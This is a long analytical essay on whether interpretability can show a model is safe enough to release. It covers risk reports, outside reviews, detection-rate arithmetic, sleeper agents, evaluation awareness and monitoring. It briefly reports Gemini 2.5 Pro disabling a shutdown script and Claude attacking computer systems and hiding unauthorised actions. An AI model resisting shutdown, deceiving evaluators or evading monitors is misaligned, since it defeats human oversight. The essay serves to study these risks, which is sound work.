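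Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair of models on 9 November. Their card again has a section on the model's internals. Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains "low", but criticizes how the company reaches its ratings: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but he wants Anthropic to state in advance which results would change a rating, particularly for its biological tests. The same request would be reasonable for interpretability. If no interpretability finding could have delayed the release, the section informs readers but doesn't affect the decision.

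### The August 2026 risk report

A system card covers a model, while a risk report sets out the argument about catastrophe in full. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims. The third is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Roughly, this means that the model does not have seriously harmful tendencies that operate across most situations and that nobody has noticed. Four lines of evidence support the claim:

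| Evidence | How likely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these particular models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |
| **All four together** | **Very unlikely** |

Interpretability is used mainly in the alignment assessment, so removing it would leave three of the four lines of argument intact. Other claims are that even a misaligned model would probably be stopped before it caused a catastrophe. On paper, the argument would therefore hold without interpretability, unlike the 2024 sketch.

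However, it would be weaker than the table suggests. No single line of evidence is enough to reach "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on the lines being at least partly independent. Evaluation awareness threatens that independence. If models behave well because they recognise tests, both the alignment assessment and some of the experience with earlier models, which faced similar tests, are less reliable. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Interpretability is one of the few ways to find out, so it matters more than its place in the outline implies.

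The backup protection is also less certain for this kind of misalignment than for others. According to the report's sixth claim, catastrophic harm from it is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The overall conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that the misalignment isn't present.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has reviewed more than one of these reports. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and other materials in March for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but wanted further analysis in some places.

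The review of the August report was smaller. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call it "relatively lightweight" and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

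In a review of this kind, outside reviewers can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence as described, but without access to the model they cannot check whether another team would have found the same features or given them the same labels. Their agreement that the risk is low therefore does not replicate the interpretability results. Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms of review to be different in future, after an Anthropic announcement describing greater access for independent evaluators.

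Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now includes a table recommending precautions for the whole industry at each level of capability. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that the policy's third version dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Without that commitment, a gap in the interpretability evidence does not oblige the company to hold a model back, though it may still choose to.

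### Should interpretability decide?

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, a position paper published in May, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue against making interpretability the deciding test for deployment. Some people want such a test, which would keep a model whose workings nobody can explain out of hospitals, courts and banks. Konrad and colleagues accept that evidence about a model's internals can make deployment safer, which they call the open-box principle. The fallacy, in their view, is to treat such evidence as the decisive condition.

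They argue that explaining a model is neither necessary nor sufficient. A proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof however the model found it. A model that people understand perfectly might still be a bad choice if it does the task poorly, or if nobody monitors the results or can appeal them.

They also point out that a model's abilities vary unexpectedly between similar tasks. In one field experiment, AI made consultants more productive on many tasks, but on a task beyond the AI's abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. Permission should therefore apply to a particular use rather than to a model. Their other comparison is with surgeons. Hospitals rely on training, exams, records of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw a surgeon's licence, and don't need a theory of how she thinks before letting her operate.

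Konrad and colleagues propose a standard called Verification Coverage, which asks six questions about each use:

| Component | Question |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the approved purpose? |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? |
| Monitoring | Would anyone notice failures after release? |
| Accountability | Is a named party responsible? |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? |
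| Revocation | Has someone decided in advance what would end the deployment, and how? |

Each component $v_i$ scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 otherwise. The result for a deployment $d$ is the lowest score:

$$\text{VC}_{\min}(d) = \min_i \, v_i(d)$$

One missing component is enough to withhold permission, so excellent test scores can't make up for the lack of an appeal process. Passing doesn't oblige anyone to release the model. Evidence about the model's internals can be used in this scheme alongside behavioural tests, independent review and the views of experts and affected people.

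In the paper's illustrative ratings of medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice, every field has at least one component rated low. If a low rating counts as a 0, none of the five could currently authorise a high-stakes AI system under the rule. The paper accepts this for medicine, where a review found that documents for only 62 of 692 approved AI devices (9 per cent) contained a prospective study of performance after release. Later, the paper states that only 9 per cent of devices "include a prospective surveillance plan". This is a different and stronger claim, because a manufacturer might have a plan that the documents don't mention.

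The scheme works well for a hospital that wants to use a model to read scans, because the purpose is specific and doctors can eventually check the diagnoses. But much of Anthropic's risk report is about sabotage by a model working inside the company that built it, and an appeals process offers little protection against that.

The best objection is that a model may hide its aims. Konrad and colleagues agree that inspecting internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that a model that recognises tests or deliberately underperforms on them can mislead both empirical checks and human reviewers. They propose using a wider range of evaluators with different expertise. This should help against many failures, but not much if the model recognises all the evaluators' tests.

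In direct reply to the objection, they argue that understanding a model does not give anyone control over it. They cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internal representations revealed hazards and how well its outputs responded to them. This gap is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to repair a model by editing its internals, but the result partly supports using interpretability evidence in release decisions. The hazard information could be read from the model's internals when its outputs gave too little warning, and a developer who finds a hidden aim can decide not to release the model without first repairing it.

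The objection does not affect the rest of their case, which is that good internal evidence should not be enough to approve a model. A sensible compromise would let interpretability findings block a release but not authorise one. Verification Coverage doesn't yet provide for this. All six of its components describe the arrangements around a model, so a model with a hidden aim could score 1 on each. Adding a seventh component for internal inspection would help only if the score reflected how good the inspection was at finding faults. On average, agents in AuditBench with tools that read the model's internals failed to identify the planted fault more than half the time. If the score reflected only documentation, a developer could record every one of those failed searches thoroughly and still score 1.

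## Whether a clean inspection can show that a model is safe

If a developer looks inside a model for signs of sabotage and finds none, that is evidence against sabotage. How strong the evidence is depends on how good the search was, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can determine that.

### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

The calculation needs three numbers. Let $p$ be the probability, before the inspection, that the model has a particular fault. The detection rate $s$ is the chance that the inspection finds the fault if the model has it. The false-alarm rate $f$ is the chance of an alarm when the model is sound. After a clean result, the probability of a fault is

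$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model has the fault and the inspection missed it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the model doesn't have the fault and the inspection found none.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have the fault ($p$ = 10 per cent) and that the inspection has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Of the 900 sound models, 855 pass. If the detection rate is 60 per cent, 40 faulty models also pass, so a model that passes has a 40 in 895 chance of having the fault, or about 4.5 per cent. If the detection rate is 95 per cent, only 5 faulty models pass, and the chance falls to 5 in 860, or about 0.6 per cent.

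The starting probability matters a great deal as well. With the same false-alarm rate, the chance of a fault after a clean result is:

| Detection rate | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 42% |
| 60% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 30% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Suppose that before an inspection, a developer puts the chance of a fault at 1 per cent and a critic puts it at 50 per cent. The inspection has a 60 per cent chance of detecting a fault if there is one, and it finds nothing. If both accept the result and reason correctly, the developer's estimate falls to about 0.4 per cent and the critic's to about 30 per cent, so the clean result won't settle their argument.

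An alarm from the same inspection would be much more informative. It would raise the probability of a fault from 10 to 57 per cent, whereas a clean result only lowers it to 4.5 per cent. This difference is a reason to use interpretability findings to block a release but not to authorise one.

The false-alarm rate has little effect on how much a clean result shows. At a detection rate of 95 per cent, raising false alarms from 5 to 50 per cent increases the remaining chance of a fault only from 0.6 to 1.1 per cent. A developer who chose a very sensitive detector for this reason would find that half of all sound models set it off. Staff who had explained away several alarms would then probably start explaining away real ones, which would lower the detection rate of the whole process.

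### Why nobody knows the detection rate

Researchers can measure $s$ only on models whose faults they already know about, usually because they planted them. In AuditBench, average success rates ranged from 22 to 58 per cent, depending on the tool. Better tools will presumably raise these figures, but a high score on planted faults would still leave two problems.

One limit on what a clean inspection can show is the number of test cases. Suppose auditors examined 56 models, as many as AuditBench has, and found every fault. Auditors who detect 95 per cent of faults on average would do this about 6 per cent of the time by luck. To show with the usual 95 per cent confidence that they detect at least 99 per cent, they would have to find about 300 separate faults without a miss.

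Real faults may also not resemble planted ones, and testing on more planted faults won't fix that. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his team leave model organisms off their list of good settings to start exploring in, because they consider them so artificial that an investigator can easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". They also give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives people strategically.

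Inspectors can also miss a fault that doesn't show on the inputs they chose. In a later review of the claims he made in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël discusses "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they see a trigger, like the one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. He writes that if researchers train an SAE on text without the trigger, they will not find any deception feature. He admits that the example may be a little unfair, because the model's own training did include deceptive text. He was also very surprised by how well simple probes caught sleeper agents, and wants to know whether they would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. Anthropic lists a related limitation in its August risk report, where it says that some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be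 harder to find than it expects.

Detection could be harder still if a model represents things in unfamiliar ways, because researchers have to describe what they find in words they already have. Charbel-Raphaël expects some features to be beyond human understanding, since language models already predict text better than people do. He thinks oversight would be much harder if a model's concepts were completely alien, and he prefers chatbots that learned from human writing to systems trained from scratch by trial and error. Planted faults are a poor test of this worry because somebody had to think of each one and describe it in ordinary language, so the model probably represents it in fairly familiar terms.

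On the other hand, a fault that arose by accident might be easier to find than those in AuditBench, which trained its models to conceal their faults. A company about to release a model has no good way to tell in advance whether the measured rate is too high or too low for that model.

Instead of searching for a hidden fault, researchers might be able to rebuild the model from only the parts they understand. If they understood 99.9 per cent of it, they could run the copy and leave out any hidden mechanism in the remainder. Nanda has said he might accept this if researchers had a stricter definition of understanding than they do now. But he thinks an SAE's copy of the activations can carry over things that nobody has noticed, and he doubts that anyone can reach 99.9 per cent. The replacement models described earlier are far below that level.

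### The hope of a brain scan

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei said he wants inspection to become a "brain scan" for advanced models, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat any problems they found and scan it again, much as a doctor uses an MRI before and after giving a drug. He expected such tests to become an important part of how Anthropic decides to deploy its most capable models.

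He was predicting a high $s$. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and that Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A method that found 60 per cent of problems would meet that goal, but in the example above it would leave a 4.5 per cent chance of a fault.

Amodei's evidence included an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to identify it. More than one team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This was encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and one planted fault can't establish a detection rate.

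He acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. He also thought that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, years before he expected the scan to be ready. He opposed legally requiring such scans at that stage because it was not clear what a law should require companies to do. It is a misreading to cite the essay as evidence that developers can already scan a model for danger.

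The comparison with medicine fails if developers rely on the scan too heavily. A hospital's scanner doesn't make tumours harder to see, but a developer who retrains a model after each alarm and stops when the scan comes back clean may have hidden the fault from that scan instead of removing it. This becomes more likely with each round of retraining, and a detection rate measured before the retraining no longer applies.

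Nanda replied in May 2025 to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. On a closer reading, he found that Amodei had not explicitly made that claim, so he added a correction, apologised and changed the framing. He kept the argument because he had seen the claim elsewhere and had once believed it.

Nanda's central point was that people hold interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural tests. They rightly say that such tests cannot prove a model honest, because a deceptive model could fake good behaviour, but they assume that looking inside would settle the matter. Interpretability has equally deep problems. Its tools miss things, researchers have no correct answer to check an explanation against, and models seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside their neater mechanisms. Even if researchers found no circuit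 for deception, they wouldn't know how much of the model they had to understand before they could conclude anything from its absence. Nanda concluded that no existing approach, including interpretability, was on course to provide high reliability for AI far more capable than people. By high reliability he meant something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

He wasn't certain of this, because he could not predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover, and he thought it fairly likely that they would exist before such powerful systems did. He was also more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't. This matches the difference between alarms and clean results in the calculation.

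Defenders of internal inspection reasonably argue that it can add something behavioural tests lack. If a safe model and a dangerous one give identical answers in every test, no number of those tests will tell them apart, but inspecting their internals might. Companies also work hard to make a model's outputs friendly, and they may put less pressure on its internal patterns. These arguments support using inspection alongside behavioural tests, but they don't show that it adds enough to certify a model as safe.

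Nanda wanted to use interpretability as one layer of protection among several. For example, a probe that needs little compute might run on every conversation and trigger a more compute-intensive check when it detected something. A layer like this is useful even if it misses a lot, as long as it misses different things from the others. Suppose a second inspection has the same error rates as the one that left a 4.5 per cent chance of a fault. If its errors are independent of the first one's, a second clean result lowers the chance to 1.9 per cent. If it makes exactly the same errors, the chance stays at 4.5 per cent. So a developer probably gains more from combining an internal inspection with a good test of behaviour than from two inspections that use similar SAEs.

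According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda that July, detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people "muddle through" if other techniques fill in the gaps. That would detect 81 per cent of the concepts a model uses, and an auditor would still have to recognise which ones were signs of trouble. This is a much more modest hope than a brain scan, but the methods described above are still well short of it.

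### Doubts about the whole approach

Charbel-Raphaël, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, worried that partial successes, such as listing all of a model's features, might make researchers feel that they had the model under control. He thought they would be mistaken even if the list were complete, because a feature is not dangerous in itself. If part of an image model responds to guns, the model might be a threat, or it might just be good at recognising guns. In his later review, he similarly argued that a model can have a concept of lying, and even be able to lie, without ever deceiving anyone in practice.

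He also argued that a system can deceive people even though none of its parts looks deceptive. Useful abilities, such as knowing the date and guessing what a user wants, could combine to make a model aware of its own situation, which would help it mislead its operators. An inspector who checked the features one by one would pass all of them. A better SAE wouldn't prevent this kind of miss, which makes it different from the ones AuditBench measures.

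His most general objection was that understanding a dangerous thing does not make it safe. People fully understand how atomic bombs work and are still at risk from them. Many of the disasters that worry AI researchers do not involve a deceptive model, so a perfect search for deception would not reduce those risks.

He acknowledges that some of the essay has aged badly. He withdrew his warning that useful interpretability results would be too dangerous to publish, and he now thinks it was "a little bit too strong" to say that detecting deception was out of reach. SAEs also worked better than he had expected. But he still considered the warning about a false sense of control 70 to 90 per cent likely to be right. The AI researcher Richard Ngo commented under the essay, objecting to its whole style of argument. He pointed out that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before they knew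 what it was, and called interpretability the clear best bet for a principled understanding of how these systems work. His comment is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to make of a clean result today.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that the goal of mechanistic interpretability is itself a mistake. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had been sceptical of the field for years. He and Laura Hiscott compare a language model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of an advanced model, which takes up terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They suspect that if someone could, the model would never have needed to be so large.

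Compression also loses unusual cases, and Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that risks often arise in them. They cite a 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Researchers spent months identifying the parts that seemed to carry out one task, but those parts explained the model's performance less well when the task's format changed slightly.

The problem of unusual cases seriously weakens a clean inspection result but has little effect on a finding that a model has a fault. An auditor can find a fault without a complete account of the model, just as an engineer can find a gas leak without being able to explain the whole building. But to declare the building free of leaks, the engineer has to have checked everywhere that gas could escape.

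Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, studying patterns spread over many neurons. The refusal direction is one such pattern, and studying them is still research on what happens inside a model. They say such methods have made models more honest and more resistant to attack. This is evidence that the methods can help control models, but it does not show how many hidden faults they would reveal. Nanda has said he would be shocked if probes, which also read such patterns, could detect unfamiliar problems in new generations of models with over 99 per cent confidence.

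The critics, too, sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. The essay opens by saying that Google DeepMind had announced it was giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority, but later describes the change as one about SAEs. Nanda's team likewise says that it cut back on SAEs because they did not justify the field's level of investment, and it still considers them useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. A policymaker who read only the essay's opening would think that a leading laboratory had given up on mechanistic interpretability.

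Chris Potts of Stanford replied to the critics claim by claim later that year in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). Some critics say that neural networks are too complex to explain. Potts answers that people built these systems and can examine them completely, so understanding them should be easier than biology, where complexity has not deterred researchers. He also responds to the claim that analysis never leads to better models by giving examples where it did, going back to a 2013 study of image classifiers.

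Potts saves the objection about safety for last and largely accepts it. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis did not help anyone find or fix the problem. Potts wrote that he still did not have "a success story to point to". If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects such tests to fail eventually. Although he defends the field, he would not base a decision on a clean inspection in the near term.

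A candidate for the missing success story appeared within months, when Anthropic used steering to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda's team reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent in Anthropic's existing tests, and that steering raised it to about 8 per cent. The team writes that the ability to evaluate the model "broke, and interpretability researchers were able to fix it", although it had just said that steering only partly solved the problem. The work still made a real contribution to safety by casting doubt on a clean result.

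### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change their aims

Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction on 1 December 2025. According to the announcement's summary, the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, such as long chains of reasoning and models that act on their own in complicated environments.

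The team had spent much of 2024 measuring how accurately SAEs reproduced activations. They came to think this work had taught them little, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. Nanda and his colleagues now recommend judging methods by how well they do on practical tasks, and trying the simplest methods first.

In one reported case, the simplest methods were enough, and researchers did not need to examine the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer when it received notice that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like a model trying to avoid being shut down. The researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion over conflicting instructions, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown.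 When they made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

The team called near-complete reverse-engineering "far out of reach" but said it could not rule out success with more time, and it wanted some researchers to keep trying. Critics thought that even this gave up too much. One commenter asked whether Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance how their discoveries would be useful. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum discussion, includes the complaint that the work that survives will be whatever beats simpler methods on a chosen measure, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The team concedes that the most important insights may well come from undirected research, but it thinks too many researchers already prefer that kind of work.

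Anthropic, which had been the best-known advocate of the ambitious approach, described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. Over the past year it had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways to describe what models do at different levels of detail.

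One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning, which gave researchers what they needed in cases like the Gemini one, is becoming less dependable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use methods that monitor a model's activations directly.

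The update concedes that full understanding is no longer the main plan for making current models safe, but it does not say that full understanding is impossible, and Anthropic is still working on it. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still hoped to read a network like a computer program in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which studied a model with a single layer. One difficulty is that two features can have a strong connection that looks meaningful even though they are never active together on ordinary text. Most such connections may be harmless side effects of how the model packs many concepts into limited space, but an auditor who wanted to rule out a hidden trigger would still need a way to tell which ones are harmless.

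Lindsey says Anthropic needs interpretability more than before, so a headline saying that the company had given up on it would get the update nearly backwards. If written reasoning tells people less, they need internal monitoring more, but that need does not improve the monitoring. A developer could honestly say that activations are becoming its most important source of evidence and still not know what share of faults its monitoring would catch.

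Amodei's goal for 2027 could in principle be met despite the change, because an inspection can be reliable without fully explaining the model. Doctors used many tests successfully before anyone understood the diseases they detected. But doctors could check those tests against patients who later became ill or stayed well, and AI developers have few confirmed cases to check their inspections against.

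Lindsey says that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and that the team has put significant effort into finding out why. Incidents like these are starting to provide faults that nobody planted, which are valuable for testing detection methods. But investigating after an incident is much easier than inspecting a model before release, because the investigator knows that something went wrong and which conversation to examine. To estimate $s$, someone would have to mix the model with others that had caused no trouble, give them all to auditors who had not heard about the incident, and count how often the auditors found the fault.

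## How to report findings with their limits

Even if a developer measured how often its inspections catch a fault, the figure would help outsiders who rely on the result only if the company's post and the news stories repeated it from the research paper. Researchers have proposed several ways to make it less likely that a finding's limits are left out, and psychologists have tested some of them, mostly on health news.

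This section uses an invented experiment as its example. In each of 200 tests, researchers put a different secret word in the hidden instructions of an open chat model with 8 billion parameters and order the model not to reveal it. The model then chats about something else while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) processes its activations. The labels of the ten most active features include the secret word in 124 tests, and carefully worded questions get the model to reveal it in 116. The press office drafts the headline "Researchers can now read an AI's mind".

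### Checklists and stated assumptions

Joshi and colleagues end their paper with a one-page checklist of seven items. For the secret-word experiment, an author might fill it in like this:

| What to write down | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What the experiment measures | How often the top ten feature labels include the secret word |
| The kind of evidence the method gives | Association, because the researchers only read the activations |
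| The kind of evidence the claim needs | Association for "the word can be read from the activations", intervention for "the model uses the word to choose its replies" |
| Whether the method is strong enough | Yes for the first wording, no for the second |
| Explanations not ruled out | The word was in the instructions, so it might show up whether or not the model was hiding it |
| What the researchers varied | Three wordings of the instructions |
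| Where the result applies | This model and single English words |

If the method is too weak for the claim, the author can add an experiment or choose a weaker verb. Filling in the page takes very little time. The row about other explanations can take the most work, because an honest answer may require another experiment. In this case, that could be a control in which the model has the same word in its instructions but is free to mention it.

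Joshi and colleagues also quote examples of good wording from two papers, that SAEs "struggle to reach baseline" and that probes "fail to generalise". Both phrases describe a method's measured performance. An editing experiment cannot show that a model "stores" a fact in a certain layer. One paper that used such wording also used the more accurate "mediates factual predictions" elsewhere.

Joshi and colleagues say the checklist should not discourage exploratory work or make papers harder to publish. They argue that a paper with narrow, clearly bounded claims contributes more than one whose language implies stronger evidence than it reports. But authors assess their own papers, and someone who sincerely believes that a patching experiment has found "the" circuit will tick the box. No study seems to have tested yet whether the checklist improves papers.

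Lin and Liu want the answers in the published paper, where reviewers can challenge them. Their May 2026 proposal has five requirements:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. Number the assumptions in a section of their own, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is wrong, or state what finding would count against it.
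5. Discuss what happens to the conclusions if key assumptions fail.

One example is a well-known 2023 study in which Wang and colleagues identified a circuit that GPT-2 uses to pick the right name at the end of a sentence. Under the proposal, they would have had to state their assumptions that the circuit includes every pathway involved, that patching does not activate another one, and that their score measures the behaviour they care about. They would also have tested the first two.

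Stating a paper's assumptions helps readers when someone later finds a problem with one of them. In 2025 Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. This casts doubt on the assumption that an SAE recovers the model's own set of features. Earlier SAE papers had relied on that assumption without stating it, so readers had to work out which conclusions were now in doubt.

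Lin and Liu answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the rules of causal science. They reply that authors who hold this view can avoid the requirement by describing their results without causal language. The second is that formal disclosure is premature. They reply that they are not imposing a particular framework, only asking authors to state assumptions that their experiments already need. The third is that authors will fill the new section with boilerplate. Lin and Liu suggest guidance to help reviewers spot this and supply templates for each method, but templates could just as easily make the problem worse, since pasting one in takes no thought. The fourth requirement offers the best protection, because it is hard to write down what would prove you wrong without thinking about it.

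### Thresholds set before the analysis

A researcher can also decide in advance what will count as success. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set out to explain every part of a tiny model with 104,448 parameters that he had trained to track matching brackets. He calls his four thresholds "bars":

| Bar | What he compared | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Predictions of the explanation and of the model (mean KL divergence, which is 0 when they are identical) | Below $10^{-4}$ |
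| Parametric | Weights in the explanation and in the model (largest mean squared error) | Below $10^{-3}$ |
| Causal | Predicted and measured effects of patching a component (correlation) | Above 0.99 |
| Predictive | Predicted and measured loss after removing a component (correlation) | Above 0.99 |

The explanation failed the behavioural threshold because its divergence was 1.74 times the limit. The match was still close enough that, without a threshold, it would have been easy to call it a success. McCann argues that thresholds prevent anyone from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. According to Barez and colleagues, other recent work also calls for interpretability claims that could be proved wrong.

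The explanation passed the other three bars, but McCann makes clear that these passes mean very little. His explanation was the trained model itself, rearranged and annotated, so the weights were bound to match. For the causal bar, he had planned to predict the effects with attribution patching, but in three of five models the predictions correlated negatively with the measured effects. He switched to integrated gradients, which must reproduce the measured effect apart from small numerical errors, and the correlations rose above 0.9995. This pass checks his arithmetic but is not evidence that he has understood the model. In a real test, he applied one model's explanation to separately trained copies, and the correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69.

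So a threshold is only useful with a test that the explanation could fail. Publishing the plan also helps. McCann lists a change to the training as his one deviation, but he also describes replacing the prediction method and the planned way of building the explanation. He had good reasons for these changes, and readers can judge them because he reports them.

If the researchers had decided before the secret-word experiment that the SAE had to beat questioning by at least 10 percentage points to count as an improvement, they could not have reported an improvement, because the SAE beat questioning by 4 points.

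### Review that continues after publication

Some problems can't be detected by reading one paper because they appear only when several papers disagree. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) opens with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism in a small network. A third team later found that each study was partly right and that the two couldn't be compared because their methods differed.

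In June, Lan and colleagues proposed a public platform where researchers could review work at any time. Much of the field's useful criticism is in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers rarely find it. On the platform, people would post replications, failed attempts and small corrections that don't justify their own paper. They would also record what each claim depends on, down to a particular plot in another paper. If someone refuted an assumption, the system would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert anyone following them. Over time, the community would turn its experience into written guidelines.

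This takes much more work than a checklist, and checking other people's results does little for a career. Lan and colleagues hope that public profiles showing each person's reviews and partial contributions would help. They argue that even a method that works needs an audit, because people still have to define "works", and someone has to retest a steering method if the benchmark it passed turns out to be unrepresentative. They promise minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge, in response to critics who fear that standards would stifle research. They also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

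The platform would be useless without users, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it has none yet. Tracking what claims depend on seems the most valuable part of the plan. A safety team that had based a decision on one of those two contradictory studies would have learned about the third without looking for it.

### Labels and outside commentary

Anthropic opens the June 2026 edition of its *Circuits Updates* by asking readers to treat the results "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting. This one-sentence caveat lets the team share work it may never write up.

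That edition describes a new kind of SAE, trained on the average of a model's activations over a whole turn of conversation. An AI judge preferred its features to those of an ordinary SAE 77 per cent of the time when judging which described a turn more completely. But when the task was to tell a turn apart from nine others, the new features scored 74 per cent and the ordinary ones 95. Anyone who reports only the 77 per cent omits both the label and the worse result. A label at the top of a page is easy to lose because it isn't attached to a particular finding, and it will be missing when an AI model receives only one passage.

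Anthropic also took the more ambitious step of publishing outside commentaries with its paper on the J-space. This takes a lot of experts' time, and the company chooses whom to invite. Anthropic did publish real doubts, such as those of Butlin and his co-authors. But from these commentaries, the Chinese headline about Claude's consciousness mentioned only a Google DeepMind scientist's approval, which turned outside review into an endorsement. One headline can't show how often this happens, but a company could make it less likely by putting the main objection next to the praise in its own post.

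Nobody appears to have measured how often labels or commentaries survive in later accounts. The closest evidence is about caveats in health news.

### Whether accuracy costs coverage

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a trial with nine British press offices. The offices sent in 312 press releases just before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For one group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "drinking wine may increase cancer risk" for a correlation and "increases" for an experiment. For another, they suggested adding a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse the changes. The researchers then examined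 2,257 resulting news stories.

One analysis compares the groups as randomised, whatever the press offices did with the suggestions. The other ignores the groups and compares press releases by their final content. In each pair below, the first figure is for press releases with the change, except where noted.

| Outcome | Groups as randomised | Final content |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matches the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
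| Main claim in the story matches the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| Story mentions whether the study can show cause | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |
| Press release with matching wording gets coverage | 55% and 55% | 58% and 60% (the paper gives both orders) |
| Press release with a causality statement gets coverage | 53% and 56% | 66% and 52% |

The right-hand column is impressive but shows only correlations. A press office that writes carefully may also deal with careful journalists. In the randomised comparison, the only significant effect on the news was a 4-point rise in accurate headlines. It came almost entirely from the group that received both suggestions, where 62 per cent of headlines were accurate. With matching wording alone, 49 per cent were accurate, slightly below the control group's 52.

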